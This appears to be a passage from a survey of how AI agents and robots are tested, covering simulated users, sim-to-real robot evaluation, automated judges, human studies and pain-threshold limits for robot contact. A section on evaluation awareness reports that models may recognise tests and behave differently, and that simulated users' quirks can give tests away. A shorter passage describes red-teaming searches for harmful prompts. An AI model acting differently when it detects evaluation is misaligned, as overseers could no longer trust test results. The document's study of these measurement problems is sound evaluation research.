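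Before involving people, the researchers changed only the model that played the user and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each model. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This gap of about nine points is large enough to change a mediocre result into a respectable one, although its exact size is uncertain after only three runs.

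The simulator may affect which agent scores higher. On the retail tasks in *J-tau*, gpt-oss-120b beat Kimi K3 by 75.7% to 49.1%. On another Japanese version, built on *SEATauBench*, Kimi K3 led by 69.0% to 62.9%. The two versions give the simulator different instructions, and simulator errors caused more of the failures on J-tau. Other differences between the versions could also have contributed.

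The agent's success with real users depended on who those users were. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age band available in all four countries. The calibration error is the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, averaged over six levels of task difficulty.

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
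| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

The simulator matched speakers of African American and Indian English least closely. The agent's success rate didn't differ significantly between countries, but it did between speakers of Standard American English and African American English, and that gap grew with age. Among participants aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American English, though the second group had only 22 people. A shop that tested its agent with one standard simulated user wouldn't detect these differences.

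Here too, prompting made the simulator match some groups better and others worse. Instructing it to limit its politeness improved the match for Indian participants by 6.2 points and for speakers of African American English by 4.9, but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving the simulated user a local name and city improved the match for India by 7.9 points and worsened it for Kenya by 8.6.

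### Do simulated users overstate success?

The two studies seem to disagree. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode". GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulations could both underestimate and overestimate an agent's success with people. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

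Part of that second pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated user and took three tasks from each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time still has a one-in-three chance of five failures in a row, so some tasks labelled 0% were easier than that. Similarly, luck raised the scores of some tasks labelled 100%. If the researchers had run the tasks again with the same simulator, the success rates at both extremes would have moved towards the middle.

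The choice of tasks also fixes the average simulated success rate at 50%. The agent's success rate with all US participants was 45.2%, about five points lower. With speakers of Standard American English, it was 50.6%, very close to the simulated rate, but the calibration error was still 11.7 points. The averages matched because the errors on easy and hard tasks cancelled out. A developer can therefore get the right average from a simulator and still be misled about which tasks need work.

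Two opposite effects of simulation could explain both studies' results. A simulator leaves out difficulties that people cause, such as misunderstandings and half-answered questions, but it also makes mistakes of its own. Suppose an agent would succeed 80% of the time with a faultless user. If people's mistakes ruin 15% of its conversations, it succeeds with them 68% of the time. Testing it with a capable simulator that ruins only 5% would overestimate its success rate at 76%, while a weak simulator that ruins 40% would greatly underestimate it at 48%.

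There is evidence for both effects. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation. As evidence for the other effect, reviewers for *τ²-bench* found that the simulator's own errors made the task impossible in about one in eight of the retail and airline conversations they read. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which 137 of 500 workflows failed with an ordinary simulator although the assistant had picked the right tool 99.98% of the time. A language model that reviewed the failed conversations classed half of the simulator's deviations as drift from the goal, such as skipping a step. A better simulation method cut the failed workflows to 34, so most of the original failures did not reflect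 the assistant's performance.

A lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulated user is more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that user models trained on real conversations substantially lowered assistants' measured performance, and interprets the drop as exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. But the four specialised models in the 451-person study also produced lower success rates than the human users did, which the researchers attributed to the models' trouble following a complicated role. *SEATauBench* (2026) offers a sensible way to separate these effects. It labels serious simulator errors by whether they help the agent, for instance by giving away information too freely, or hinder it, although its charts combine the two.

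No fixed correction will turn a simulated success rate into a real one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents on a wide range of tasks, then having people work with the agents on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators, the simulator results deserve more trust.

### Role-play and real work

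The participants in both studies were playing a part too. They tried to complete someone else's errand from a written description. A real customer knows which keyboard they own, but a participant can misread the description, and some of the failures blamed on users may have come from such misreadings. If so, the agents would do better with real customers than with these participants. But real customers also have money at stake, and may get angrier or give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulated customers with real purchases, points out that the τ-bench user can't decline its goal. The human participants also had instructions to complete the task.

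Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, start from real work instead of role-play. They collected sessions in which people built websites, games and other products with an agent, and compared six simulators on 351 of these sessions, from 348 users in 23 languages. For each session, their simulator receives a profile of the original user's goal, requirements, manner and reasons for stopping. Each simulation begins with the original user's first message and files. A new agent then does the work, and the simulator responds to what it produces.

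The new agent behaves differently from the one in the old session, so that session doesn't contain the correct replies. To test which measures of a simulator's quality can be trusted, the researchers planted ten faults in simulated users. For example, they told some users to approve broken work, gave others the wrong goal, cut some off early and made some favour one agent. A good measure should score these users lower than the originals. Sets of measures from three earlier studies detected only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores were even higher for users who approved broken work than for the originals.

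The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index was little better than chance at detecting planted faults. For five of the faults, the probability that it scored a sound group of conversations above a faulty group was between 44% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. This was true even when every conversation in the faulty group had the fault. A simulator can score well on this index for writing and behaving like a customer and still accept a website that doesn't work.

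The measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose detected all ten faults, though the researchers designed the measures with these gaps in mind and counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell reliably. The measures are still weak for single conversations, where the faulty version scored lower in only 53% to 75% of pairs, depending on the fault. Some scores also rose when they should have fallen. The simulated users wrote more messages than real ones, so cutting their conversations short made them look more lifelike. None of the six simulators came first on all three of the researchers' tests, which measured how well a simulator ranked agents as real users' reactions would, matched users as a group, and matched each individual user.

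### Searching for harmful conversations

τ-bench tests ordinary errands. To find out which requests draw harmful answers from a model, testers have to search, and *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) treated this as a quality diversity problem. It used MAP-Elites, with prompts in place of kitchens. One side of the archive lists kinds of harm, such as fraud, and the other lists styles of request. Where the robot searches add random numbers to a scenario, a language model rewrites a stored prompt to suit another cell. The system under test answers the new prompt, and a judge model decides whether that answer is worse than the one to the prompt already stored.

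The result gives no failure rate, just as an archive of dropped pots gives none. The judge can also make mistakes. If it wrongly calls one harmless answer in 100 harmful, and the search tries 20 prompts per cell, even a perfectly safe model would have a false entry in about 18 of 100 cells. People should read the stored conversations before anyone counts them as failures.

A search over single prompts misses harm that builds up during a conversation. Multi-turn auditing tools, such as Anthropic's Petri, have one model play the user over many messages, and often simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. Another model then reads the whole exchange and scores it.

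The habits of simulated users matter as much in these audits as they do in customer service. Suppose a user asks a health assistant about painkillers and mentions only in the fifth message that she takes a blood thinner. The assistant should then correct its earlier advice. If the simulated patient lists every medicine in the first message, the audit will miss an assistant that fails to make such corrections. A clinician could read the transcripts and judge whether patients really talk like that. A second language model may be less useful for this check, because it may well have the same biases as the simulator about how a typical patient behaves.

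### Models that recognise a test

All these results depend on the agent behaving in the test as it would in use. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. One experimental run can't show how common it is in released models, but it shows that the rate can change substantially in training, so testers have to measure it again for each new version.

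The runs that a model recognises as tests are unlikely to be a random sample. A model may well find a staged temptation more suspicious than a request to exchange a thermostat, in which case discarding the recognised runs would remove many of the tests that matter most. If recognition were random, discarding 206 of 1,000 clean runs would do little harm, raising the 95% upper limit on the failure rate only from 0.30% to 0.38%. The count of recognised runs also excludes any recognition that the model doesn't express.

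Simulated users could reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In the experiment with GPT-5-mini, the simulator used a long dash in 59% of its messages, compared with 1.7% of messages from people. Testers can check for such clues by training a simple classifier to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. If the classifier does this easily, the agent might be able to as well.

Building tests from real usage removes some of the clues. The replays by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues keep the user's own opening message and files, but a simulator writes the later messages. Past sessions also include only what people asked of earlier agents, so they leave out requests people will make once agents can do more.

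## Do simulated tests predict what physical robots do?

Tests with simulated robots, like tests with simulated customers, can predict the average success rate correctly but get individual tasks wrong. Researchers can check whether a simulator produces the same success rate, the same ranking of policies or the same failures as physical tests, and a simulator can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

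### Three kinds of agreement

Suppose the kitchen robot's makers test it in 100 simulated kitchens, then build the same 100 for a real arm, and the robot succeeds in 80 both times. The success rates are the same, but the 20 failures may have happened in different kitchens. Even if the simulated and real results were unrelated, they would match in about 68 kitchens, because most runs succeed either way. The number of kitchens where the robot failed both times is more informative, and chance alone would make that number about four.

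A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its success rates are wrong. If three policies succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time in reality but 60%, 40% and 20% in simulation, the simulated rates are each 30 percentage points too low, but the order is right. Such a simulator is good enough for choosing between policies, but not for deciding whether the best one is ready for people's homes.

Researchers often report the *Pearson correlation*, which is 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. It ignores a constant error, so the three policies above would score a perfect 1. The *Spearman correlation* does the same for ranks. A third measure, *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), also takes into account how much a wrong order matters. With n policies and real success rates R, it is

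MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

where the maximum covers only those policies j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of policy i. If there are none, policy i contributes zero. Suppose the real success rates are 80%, 75% and 40%. A simulator that swaps the top two gets (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.03, a small penalty for confusing two similar policies. A simulator that puts the best policy last and keeps the other two in order gets (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.40)/3 = 0.28.

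### Comparisons with robot arms

Before running a learned policy, developers can measure its validation error, which is how far its movements differ from those in recorded demonstrations it hasn't trained on. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) found this a poor guide to how well a policy works on a real robot. The study introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes made to look like the real test scenes. In a comparison of six policies on one of Google's robots, the SIMPLER ranking matched the real one on every task but one. The study reports a strong correlation between simulated and real results across more than 1,500 pairs of evaluations, with two kinds of robot and eight families of tasks.

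Building such scenes can take experts months, and physics simulators handle soft objects and liquids poorly. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) replaced the physics simulator with Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator. They trained it further on robot recordings to generate what the robot's four cameras would show next, given the current camera images and a series of planned arm positions. The policy responds to the generated images with its next movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure.

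The researchers compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 physical trials in the whole study. They report that the video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. If each version tried each combination once, its success rate in the physical trials has a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points, so those trials can't reliably rank versions only a few points apart.

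The researchers also tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or a new object for the robot to pick up, then built matching scenes by hand. For the best version, the video model predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least and the new object would lower it most. The real trials showed the same pattern, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. An MMRV of 0.06 could mean that the model ranked two of the four conditions in the wrong order when their real success rates were 12 percentage points apart.

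*DreamFAR* (2026) found that its simulator erred in the opposite direction, tending to overstate how much of a task the robot completed. The researchers tested an early and a late version of a policy, running each 32 times per task in simulation and 32 times on a real robot, and scored progress by hand. Over six combinations of policy and task, the correlation between simulated and real progress was 0.71.

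Both correlations are based on very few data points. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time, and six pairs would reach 0.71 about 6% of the time. The larger set of trials behind SIMPLER is better evidence that simulators can rank policies. Developers can't correct simulated success rates by a standard amount, because one video model's estimates were too low and another simulator's were too high. They have to measure the error for their own simulator and robot. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) offers an open alternative to closed systems such as Veo, so more laboratories should be able to measure this error. It also claims a strong correlation with real performance.

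### Predicting failure from a picture

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) estimate a robot's success rate without simulating the run. An image editor changes photographs of the robot's table, for example by adding blue light or a person standing nearby. A program then measures how unusual each edited picture is to the robot's policy by comparing the activity the picture causes in the policy's network with the activity caused by the most similar familiar pictures.

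The robot succeeded in about 65% of ordinary scenes, so the program sets the threshold for "unusual" to flag 35% of the pictures of those scenes. If it then flags 90% of the pictures with a particular change, it predicts a 10% success rate under that change.

The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 physical trials, with two policies and 12 changes to the scene. The Spearman correlations between predicted and real rankings were 0.8 and 0.7. The method correctly predicted that changing the height of the table would affect one policy much more than having a person stand close to the table. Changing the height cut that policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

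The predicted success rates were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues describe 19 points as roughly within the noise of 20 trials, which is true for a single condition. Over 12 conditions, however, chance in the trials and in the sample of 100 pictures should produce an average error of no more than about 10 points. Chance could therefore explain the error for the first policy, but the method seems to have made real errors for the second. Unrealistic editing is probably not the main cause, since the errors were no smaller with real photographs of the changed scenes, although there were only about 20 of these per condition.

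The predictions were still useful for deciding what to fix. The researchers collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to perform worst. After retraining, the policy's success rate in those conditions was two to seven times as high.

This method can't detect a danger that the camera doesn't show. A full pot and an empty one look the same with the lid on, so the kitchen robot's makers would get the same prediction for both. A physics simulation can vary the pot's weight, if someone thinks to include it.

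### Do the failures match?

Engineers need more than a ranking to know what to repair. The simulated robot has to fail in the same way as the real one, and most of the evidence that it does consists of examples. In the Veo study, the researchers told the policy to put a pink brush in a bowl, and in the generated video it reached for a banana, a more familiar object. From the videos, they found that a large share of the failures with new objects were of this kind, which suggests what training data to collect.

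Choromanski and colleagues also searched for dangerous behaviour. They generated requests and scenes that contained a hazard, then used the model Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep only those where the danger depended on both the request and the scene. The simulated robot touched a human hand when told to quickly grab a red block beside it, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. Both behaviours recurred when the researchers recreated the scenes physically with props.

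These repeats confirm that the two dangers are real, but the researchers don't report how many simulated dangers failed to appear in physical tests. Without that number, readers can't judge how much to trust the next simulated danger. The video model also makes mistakes. In one run, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. An eight-second video is also too short to show many household failures, since a user may forget the water several minutes before the robot lifts the pot.

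The scenes come from written descriptions, so they are easy to vary but hard to search systematically. Zhao and colleagues, who developed Q-DEG, point out that such methods do not search over interpretable parameters in a physics simulator, such as an object's position. A tester can prompt Veo for a cluttered counter, but can't easily find out how close together two objects must be before the robot fails.

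At ANYbotics, engineers who had worked with real robots judged whether the simulated failures were realistic. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* describes a pilot in which one navigation program succeeded in 40.3% of 429 tests and a second succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests. The search had designed those tests to make the first program fail, which gave the second an advantage. The second program still succeeded in 68.3% of the 422 tests that the search designed against it, so most of the difference remained.

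The eight engineers rated the tests 4.3 out of 5 on average for realism and relevance. Half were not concerned about the gap between simulation and reality, and the rest were only slightly concerned. One engineer had never seen the real robot fail in a way that the search hadn't already found. But they complained that the simulated sensors lacked noise, that obstacles never moved, and that real factories contain few perfect boxes and cylinders. One would still repeat the tests on the physical robot.

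This testimony is useful, but only three of the eight had used the tool themselves, and the company keeps the detailed results of its six-month deployment confidential. During the deployment, field tests of the released software revealed two new types of failure, and the engineers then asked for simulated tests aimed at them. The team learned from real trials where to search in simulation, which is a good reason to keep running both kinds of test.

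### Correcting a simulator with physical trials

A simulator with a known error can still save work. Suppose the kitchen robot succeeds in 90% of 5,000 simulated scenarios. Its makers choose 100 scenarios at random, build them and run the real arm once in each. The real arm succeeds in 78, and the simulated arm succeeded in 88 of the same 100. The corrected estimate is the simulated average plus the average difference between the real and simulated results:

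90% + (78% − 88%) = 80%

The method is called *prediction-powered inference*. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied it to robot arms. The corrected estimate is right on average, however biased the simulator is. Its precision depends on whether the real and simulated arms fail in the same scenarios. The table shows two ways the 100 pairs could have turned out.

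| | Failures mostly match | Failures unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 76 | 69 |
| Only the simulated arm succeeds | 12 | 19 |
| Only the real arm succeeds | 2 | 9 |
| Both fail | 10 | 3 |
| Corrected estimate | 80% | 80% |
| Margin of error (95%) | ±7 points | ±10 points |

Almost all of the margin of error comes from the pairs. Each pair gives a difference of −1, 0 or 1. In the first column, the variance of these differences is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, so the standard error of their average is √(0.13/100), or 3.6 points. The 5,000 simulated runs have a standard error of only 0.4 points. The square root of the sum of the two squared errors is still about 3.6 points, and doubling it gives a margin of about seven points.

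Without the simulator, 100 physical trials would give an estimate of 78% with a margin of error of about eight points. The simulator helps a little in the first column, where it would take about 130 physical trials to get the same precision without it. In the second column, the simulator makes the estimate worse.

Badithela and colleagues report similar savings. They needed 20–25% fewer physical trials to test two policies, one trained for a single task and the other for several. Their margins of error are wider than the simple calculation above would give, because their method remains valid for small samples. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. To limit the harm in such cases, one version of their method combines the corrected result with an ordinary one based only on the real trials.

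A saving of a quarter is modest for a method that needs a simulated copy of every physical scene. It could grow as simulators improve, since it depends on how often the paired results agree. But even if all 100 pairs agreed, the results could still differ in up to 3% of scenarios, by the 3/n rule. The correction can therefore help support a claim of 80% or 90% success, but not a claim of fewer than one dropped pot in 10,000 meals.

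The simulated scenarios must also be a random sample of the robot's operating conditions, and the physical scenarios must be a random sample of the simulated ones. An archive of failures isn't a random sample, because the search that produced it selected for difficult scenarios. If all 100 physical trials take place in the makers' kitchen, the correction applies only to that kitchen.

### Errors by the judge

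All these comparisons need an oracle to judge each run, and a wrong verdict can look like a difference between simulation and reality. People judged the runs in the Veo and *DreamFAR* comparisons. Human judging becomes expensive with 5,000 runs, so developers increasingly use a vision-language model to judge each run from the instruction and the recording.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, 12 of which used real robots. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, which makes them harder to spot than staged ones. The paper measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises, for which guessing gives 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, and the second-best, Gemma-4-31B-it, 0.75.

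The judges scored highest on tasks where they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between parts, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. The five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored lower than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best judge's score by about two points.

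A model that scores well on recordings from one robot may score worse on recordings from another. An earlier project measured GPT-4o's balanced accuracy at 0.89 on recordings from a single kind of robot policy, but it was 0.69 across the sources in *FailBench*. Newer models may do better, but developers would have to check this on their own recordings.

Such errors make good and bad robots look more alike. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 64% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A robot that truly succeeds in 20% of its runs would appear to succeed in 47%, because the judge would pass many of its failures. A robot that truly succeeds in 80% would appear to succeed in 79%, but only because the successes marked as failures nearly balance the failures marked as successes. About 15% of the verdicts on that robot would still be wrong, and more than a third of its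 reported failures would actually be successes.

The paired correction can remove the model judge's average error if people score the physical trials, because the difference between the real and simulated results then includes both the simulator's errors and the judge's. If the model also scores the physical trials, its errors on those trials remain in the estimate.

Even a perfect judge of success can leave out things that matter to the people nearby. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, argue that scores for completing a task overlook how people think and interact, and illustrate this by evaluating a humanoid robot's control program with Fitts' law. This law describes how long people take to point at a target of width W at a distance D:

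time = a + b log₂(2D/W)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the task. Doubling the distance to a target adds as much time as halving its width. A robot that reaches every target, but takes no longer to reach small, distant ones than large, nearby ones, would have a perfect success rate, although its timing would differ from what a co-worker might expect.

### How many comparisons included a person

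Only one of the comparisons between predicted and physical results in this section put a person in the physical scene. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, someone stood close to the table in one of the 12 conditions, with at least 20 trials for each policy. The trials measured whether the robot could still pick up the object, not whether it kept a safe distance from the person. The Veo study simulated a human hand but used props when it repeated the test physically. The other comparisons of robot arms varied objects, scenes and starting positions, and the obstacles in the ANYbotics simulations did not move.

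In a study described earlier, Bhatt and colleagues recreated four simulated runs with a person who followed a script. Wang and colleagues' care robot, also described earlier, did somewhat worse with real people than with simulated ones, and much worse when those people moved an arm. That was one small study, but it suggests that simulators that make good predictions for objects may be much less accurate once a person moves.

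The paired correction is also harder to use when a test involves people. A tester can build the same kitchen in simulation and in reality, but can't make a real user forget the water in exactly the runs where the simulated user did. Replaying a real user's recorded movements in simulation doesn't fully solve this, because the recorded movements don't change in response to the robot.

If the makers can't match any conditions between the simulated and physical trials, the simulator adds nothing to the estimate. The averages of the two sets of simulated runs cancel out, leaving only the success rate from the physical trials. The makers could instead match just the kitchen and the pot, and let the real and simulated users behave differently. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would reduce the number of physical trials needed only to the extent that dropping the pot depends on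 the kitchen rather than the user.

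## Tests with real people

The kitchen robot's makers can program a simulated user to forget the water, but they have to watch people cook to learn whether real users forget it. Researchers usually start with a laboratory user study, in which each participant does the same task in the same room while they record what happens. This works well for comparing two versions of a robot or checking whether people understand its signals, but it is a poor way to find rare behaviour.

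### Why small studies miss rare behaviour

Suppose one user in 200 does something dangerous, such as reaching under the arm while it holds the pot. A study with 30 people has a 14% chance of including at least one such user. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 598 people, calculated the same way as the number of meals without a drop.

Inviting the same people back helps only if anyone might do the dangerous thing. If every user has a 1 in 200 chance of reaching under the robot's arm at each meal, and 30 people cook 20 meals each, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will do it during the test. If one user in 200 does it at every meal and the others never do, the chance is 14% no matter how many meals the 30 people cook.

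The makers can also provoke the behaviour. Suppose a phone call just as the vegetables are ready raises the share of users who forget the water from one in 200 to one in ten. In a study with 29 people, there is a 95% chance that at least one will forget, and the makers can keep everyone safe by using cold water. As with importance sampling, they still need to know how often the phone rings at that moment in real kitchens.

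Laboratory participants also differ from later users. A researcher has briefed them and is usually watching, and most have never used the robot before. Newcomers may watch the robot's arm more closely than experienced users, but they don't know where it will move next. A study of first-time users can therefore overestimate some risks and underestimate others.

### Hidden operators and staged failures

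In a *Wizard of Oz* study, an operator secretly controls the robot while participants believe it acts by itself. Researchers can use this method to study how people respond to a robot before its software exists, and to give every participant the same failures. The method can't show how often the finished robot will fail, because the operator does the work that the software will later do.

In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) tested a robotic version of a crash cart, the trolley that holds drugs and equipment for hospital emergencies. The robot tells the user which drawer contains an item and lights up that drawer. Twelve nurses and doctors used it in a hospital training area, and 29 other people used a similar cart in a laboratory, with objects such as pencils and batteries instead of medical supplies. The cart's operator sat or stood right next to it and pretended only to monitor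 it.

The researchers staged four kinds of failure, chosen from three years of observing such carts. The cart told people to open "the drawer" without saying which one, answered three seconds late, pointed to the wrong drawer, or said that it hadn't understood. Most participants had one trial with each failure and one without any, in random order. They later watched recordings of themselves and chose the main emotion they had felt in each trial.

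Of 153 failures, 31% left people mainly confused, 26% annoyed and 20% frustrated. As failures accumulated, confusion became less common and frustration more common. Given a choice of speech, lights or both, participants mostly wanted the cart to put things right by speaking. The 36 successful trials most often left people surprised (31%) or relieved (25%).

The surprise probably comes from the study's design, since the cart failed in about four trials out of five. Someone who has just seen two failures is likely to check the next drawer carefully, while a nurse whose cart has worked for months might take the wrong drug from the drawer it lights up. The study is therefore better evidence of how people feel about a failure than of whether they would notice one. It also can't separate the effect of the hospital from that of medical training, because all the clinicians were in the hospital and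 everyone else was in the laboratory. The published sample counts of 64 from the hospital and 136 from the laboratory add up to 200, not the stated 214.

### A coffee robot in a hallway

A *supervised pilot* puts the robot where it will work, with staff available to stop it. Developers can see how people behave when they want something from the robot, get distracted or bring friends. However, a pilot usually involves few users, and its results apply mainly to the place where it ran.

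In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot arm alone with the public in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day. The researchers came by only to restock it, when no participants were there. There was no barrier, so a program paused the arm when it detected a hand in the arm's space. The robot randomly made one of four planned mistakes, such as leaving out the cup or the coffee capsule, and then corrected it. It also made unplanned mistakes, which it did not correct.

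The 49 participants ordered coffee in 39 sessions and saw 43 errors. They visibly reacted to all but one. Many of the same reactions also occurred when nothing had gone wrong, so a robot that relied on them to detect its own errors could report errors it hadn't made.

| Behaviour | Share of the 43 errors that prompted it | Share of the 39 sessions in which it occurred apart from errors |
|---|---|---|
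| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a first reaction lasted about nine seconds on average and a session more than five minutes. Even so, a smile is weak evidence of an error. A grimace is much stronger, but four out of five errors didn't cause one. Some participants also reacted to normal behaviour as if it were a mistake, for example when the robot took two cups to protect their hands from the heat.

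The researchers knew when each error had happened and looked for a reaction to it. A robot would have to infer the error from the reaction, which is harder. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) presents a competition on this problem, using webcam recordings of 45 people who watched videos of robots and humans, most of which showed a failure. The organisers' own program had a balanced accuracy of 0.504 on people who weren't in its training data, barely better than guessing. Three teams entered valid programs, and each beat the organisers' program in at least one part of the competition.

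Reactions in the hallway were also slow. The first came 19 seconds after the error on average, although the delay varied widely. That is far too late to stop a robot arm from hitting someone, but the reactions could still help developers find failures in a recording. Speech may be the most useful kind of reaction. People in groups said something informative about 96% of the errors they saw, often by discussing the cause, while people on their own did so for 15%.

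The most important result for safety is that somebody physically stepped in to help in nine of the 13 sessions with more than one error. Some of this help caused new errors because the robot couldn't recognise what the person had done. If the kitchen robot dropped a lid, its user might well reach for the lid while the arm was still moving over a hot stove.

### Behaviour that changes over weeks

Seven people came back to the coffee robot, one of them seven times. Five of them stopped filming it, and three began to walk away, look at their phones or read while it worked. Three also reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. A single visit would not have shown the researchers how people's curiosity wore off.

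The change resembles the one among Claude Code users, but seven people are too few to measure it. If three of seven lose interest, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. These seven also chose to come back, so they may have liked the robot more than most people did.

The kitchen robot's makers could look for such a change by running a pilot for several months and comparing each household's first week with its last. If users' attention is still falling when the pilot ends, the failure rate after release may be higher than the pilot's.

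### How hard a robot may touch someone

Robots that work beside people will sometimes bump into them. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, requires that unintended contact cause no more than the onset of pain. It lists limits for 29 places on the body.

Many of these limits come from DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a project funded by Germany's statutory accident insurers. Researchers at the University of Mainz and partner institutes tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes how a machine pressed a rounded plunger, 14 mm square, against the body until the participant pushed a button to report pain. The median force was 15 newtons at the chewing muscle, about the weight of 1.5 kg, and 58 newtons at the pad of the index finger. Thresholds varied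 greatly between people, with the middle 80% of participants ranging from 35 to 102 newtons at the finger.

These tests covered slow clamping by a fairly small surface. For impacts and for contact with larger, blunt surfaces, ISO/TS 15066 used provisional limits estimated from earlier literature. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), Behrens, Pliske and colleagues set out to replace those estimates with limits based on measurements from 112 people at 28 places on the body. They rejected data from corpses and animals because those experiments often use lethal loads.

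Behrens and colleagues tested clamping with a machine similar to the one in Mainz. To test impacts, they swung a pendulum at the same spot, slightly faster each time, until the participant said "stop". Participants wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow. The table gives some of the limits, in newtons, that the researchers proposed for blunt surfaces.

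| Place on the body | Clamping | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Temple | 60 | 90 |
| Abdominal muscle | 60 | 90 |
| Thigh muscle | 140 | 200 |
| Back of the hand | 150 | 250 |
| Palm | 150 | 330 |

The proposed limits are set at the 75th percentile of people's pain thresholds, like the clamping limits that ISO/TS 15066 takes from the Mainz measurements, so a contact exactly at the limit would hurt about three people in four. Behrens and colleagues assumed a workforce that is 70% male, and women felt pain at lower forces than men at several places on the body. Their model implies that clamping the breastbone at the proposed limit of 80 newtons would hurt about 93% of women and 61% of men, although only about a dozen women took that test. Early studies suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that first causes pain, so the limits still leave some margin before injury.

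The measurements also differ between studies. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz test on 11 people and found that the Mainz pressures were, on average, nearly three times as high as their own. For the abdomen, the Mainz figure was 335 newtons per square centimetre and theirs was 49. Their control group was small, but their results were much closer to those of another study, which had tested 90 men. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) likewise found that pain began below the limits in ISO/TS 15066, though it reached the most that people could bear above them. Some of the published pressure limits may therefore be too high to prevent pain. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), which reported a later trial of impacts on 37 people, attributed the large differences between studies to different contact conditions.

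The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the previously separate ISO/TS 15066, according to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. The standard's second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), gives the limits for contact between robots and people in an annex marked "informative", which means they are guidance.

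### Testing a robot against the limits

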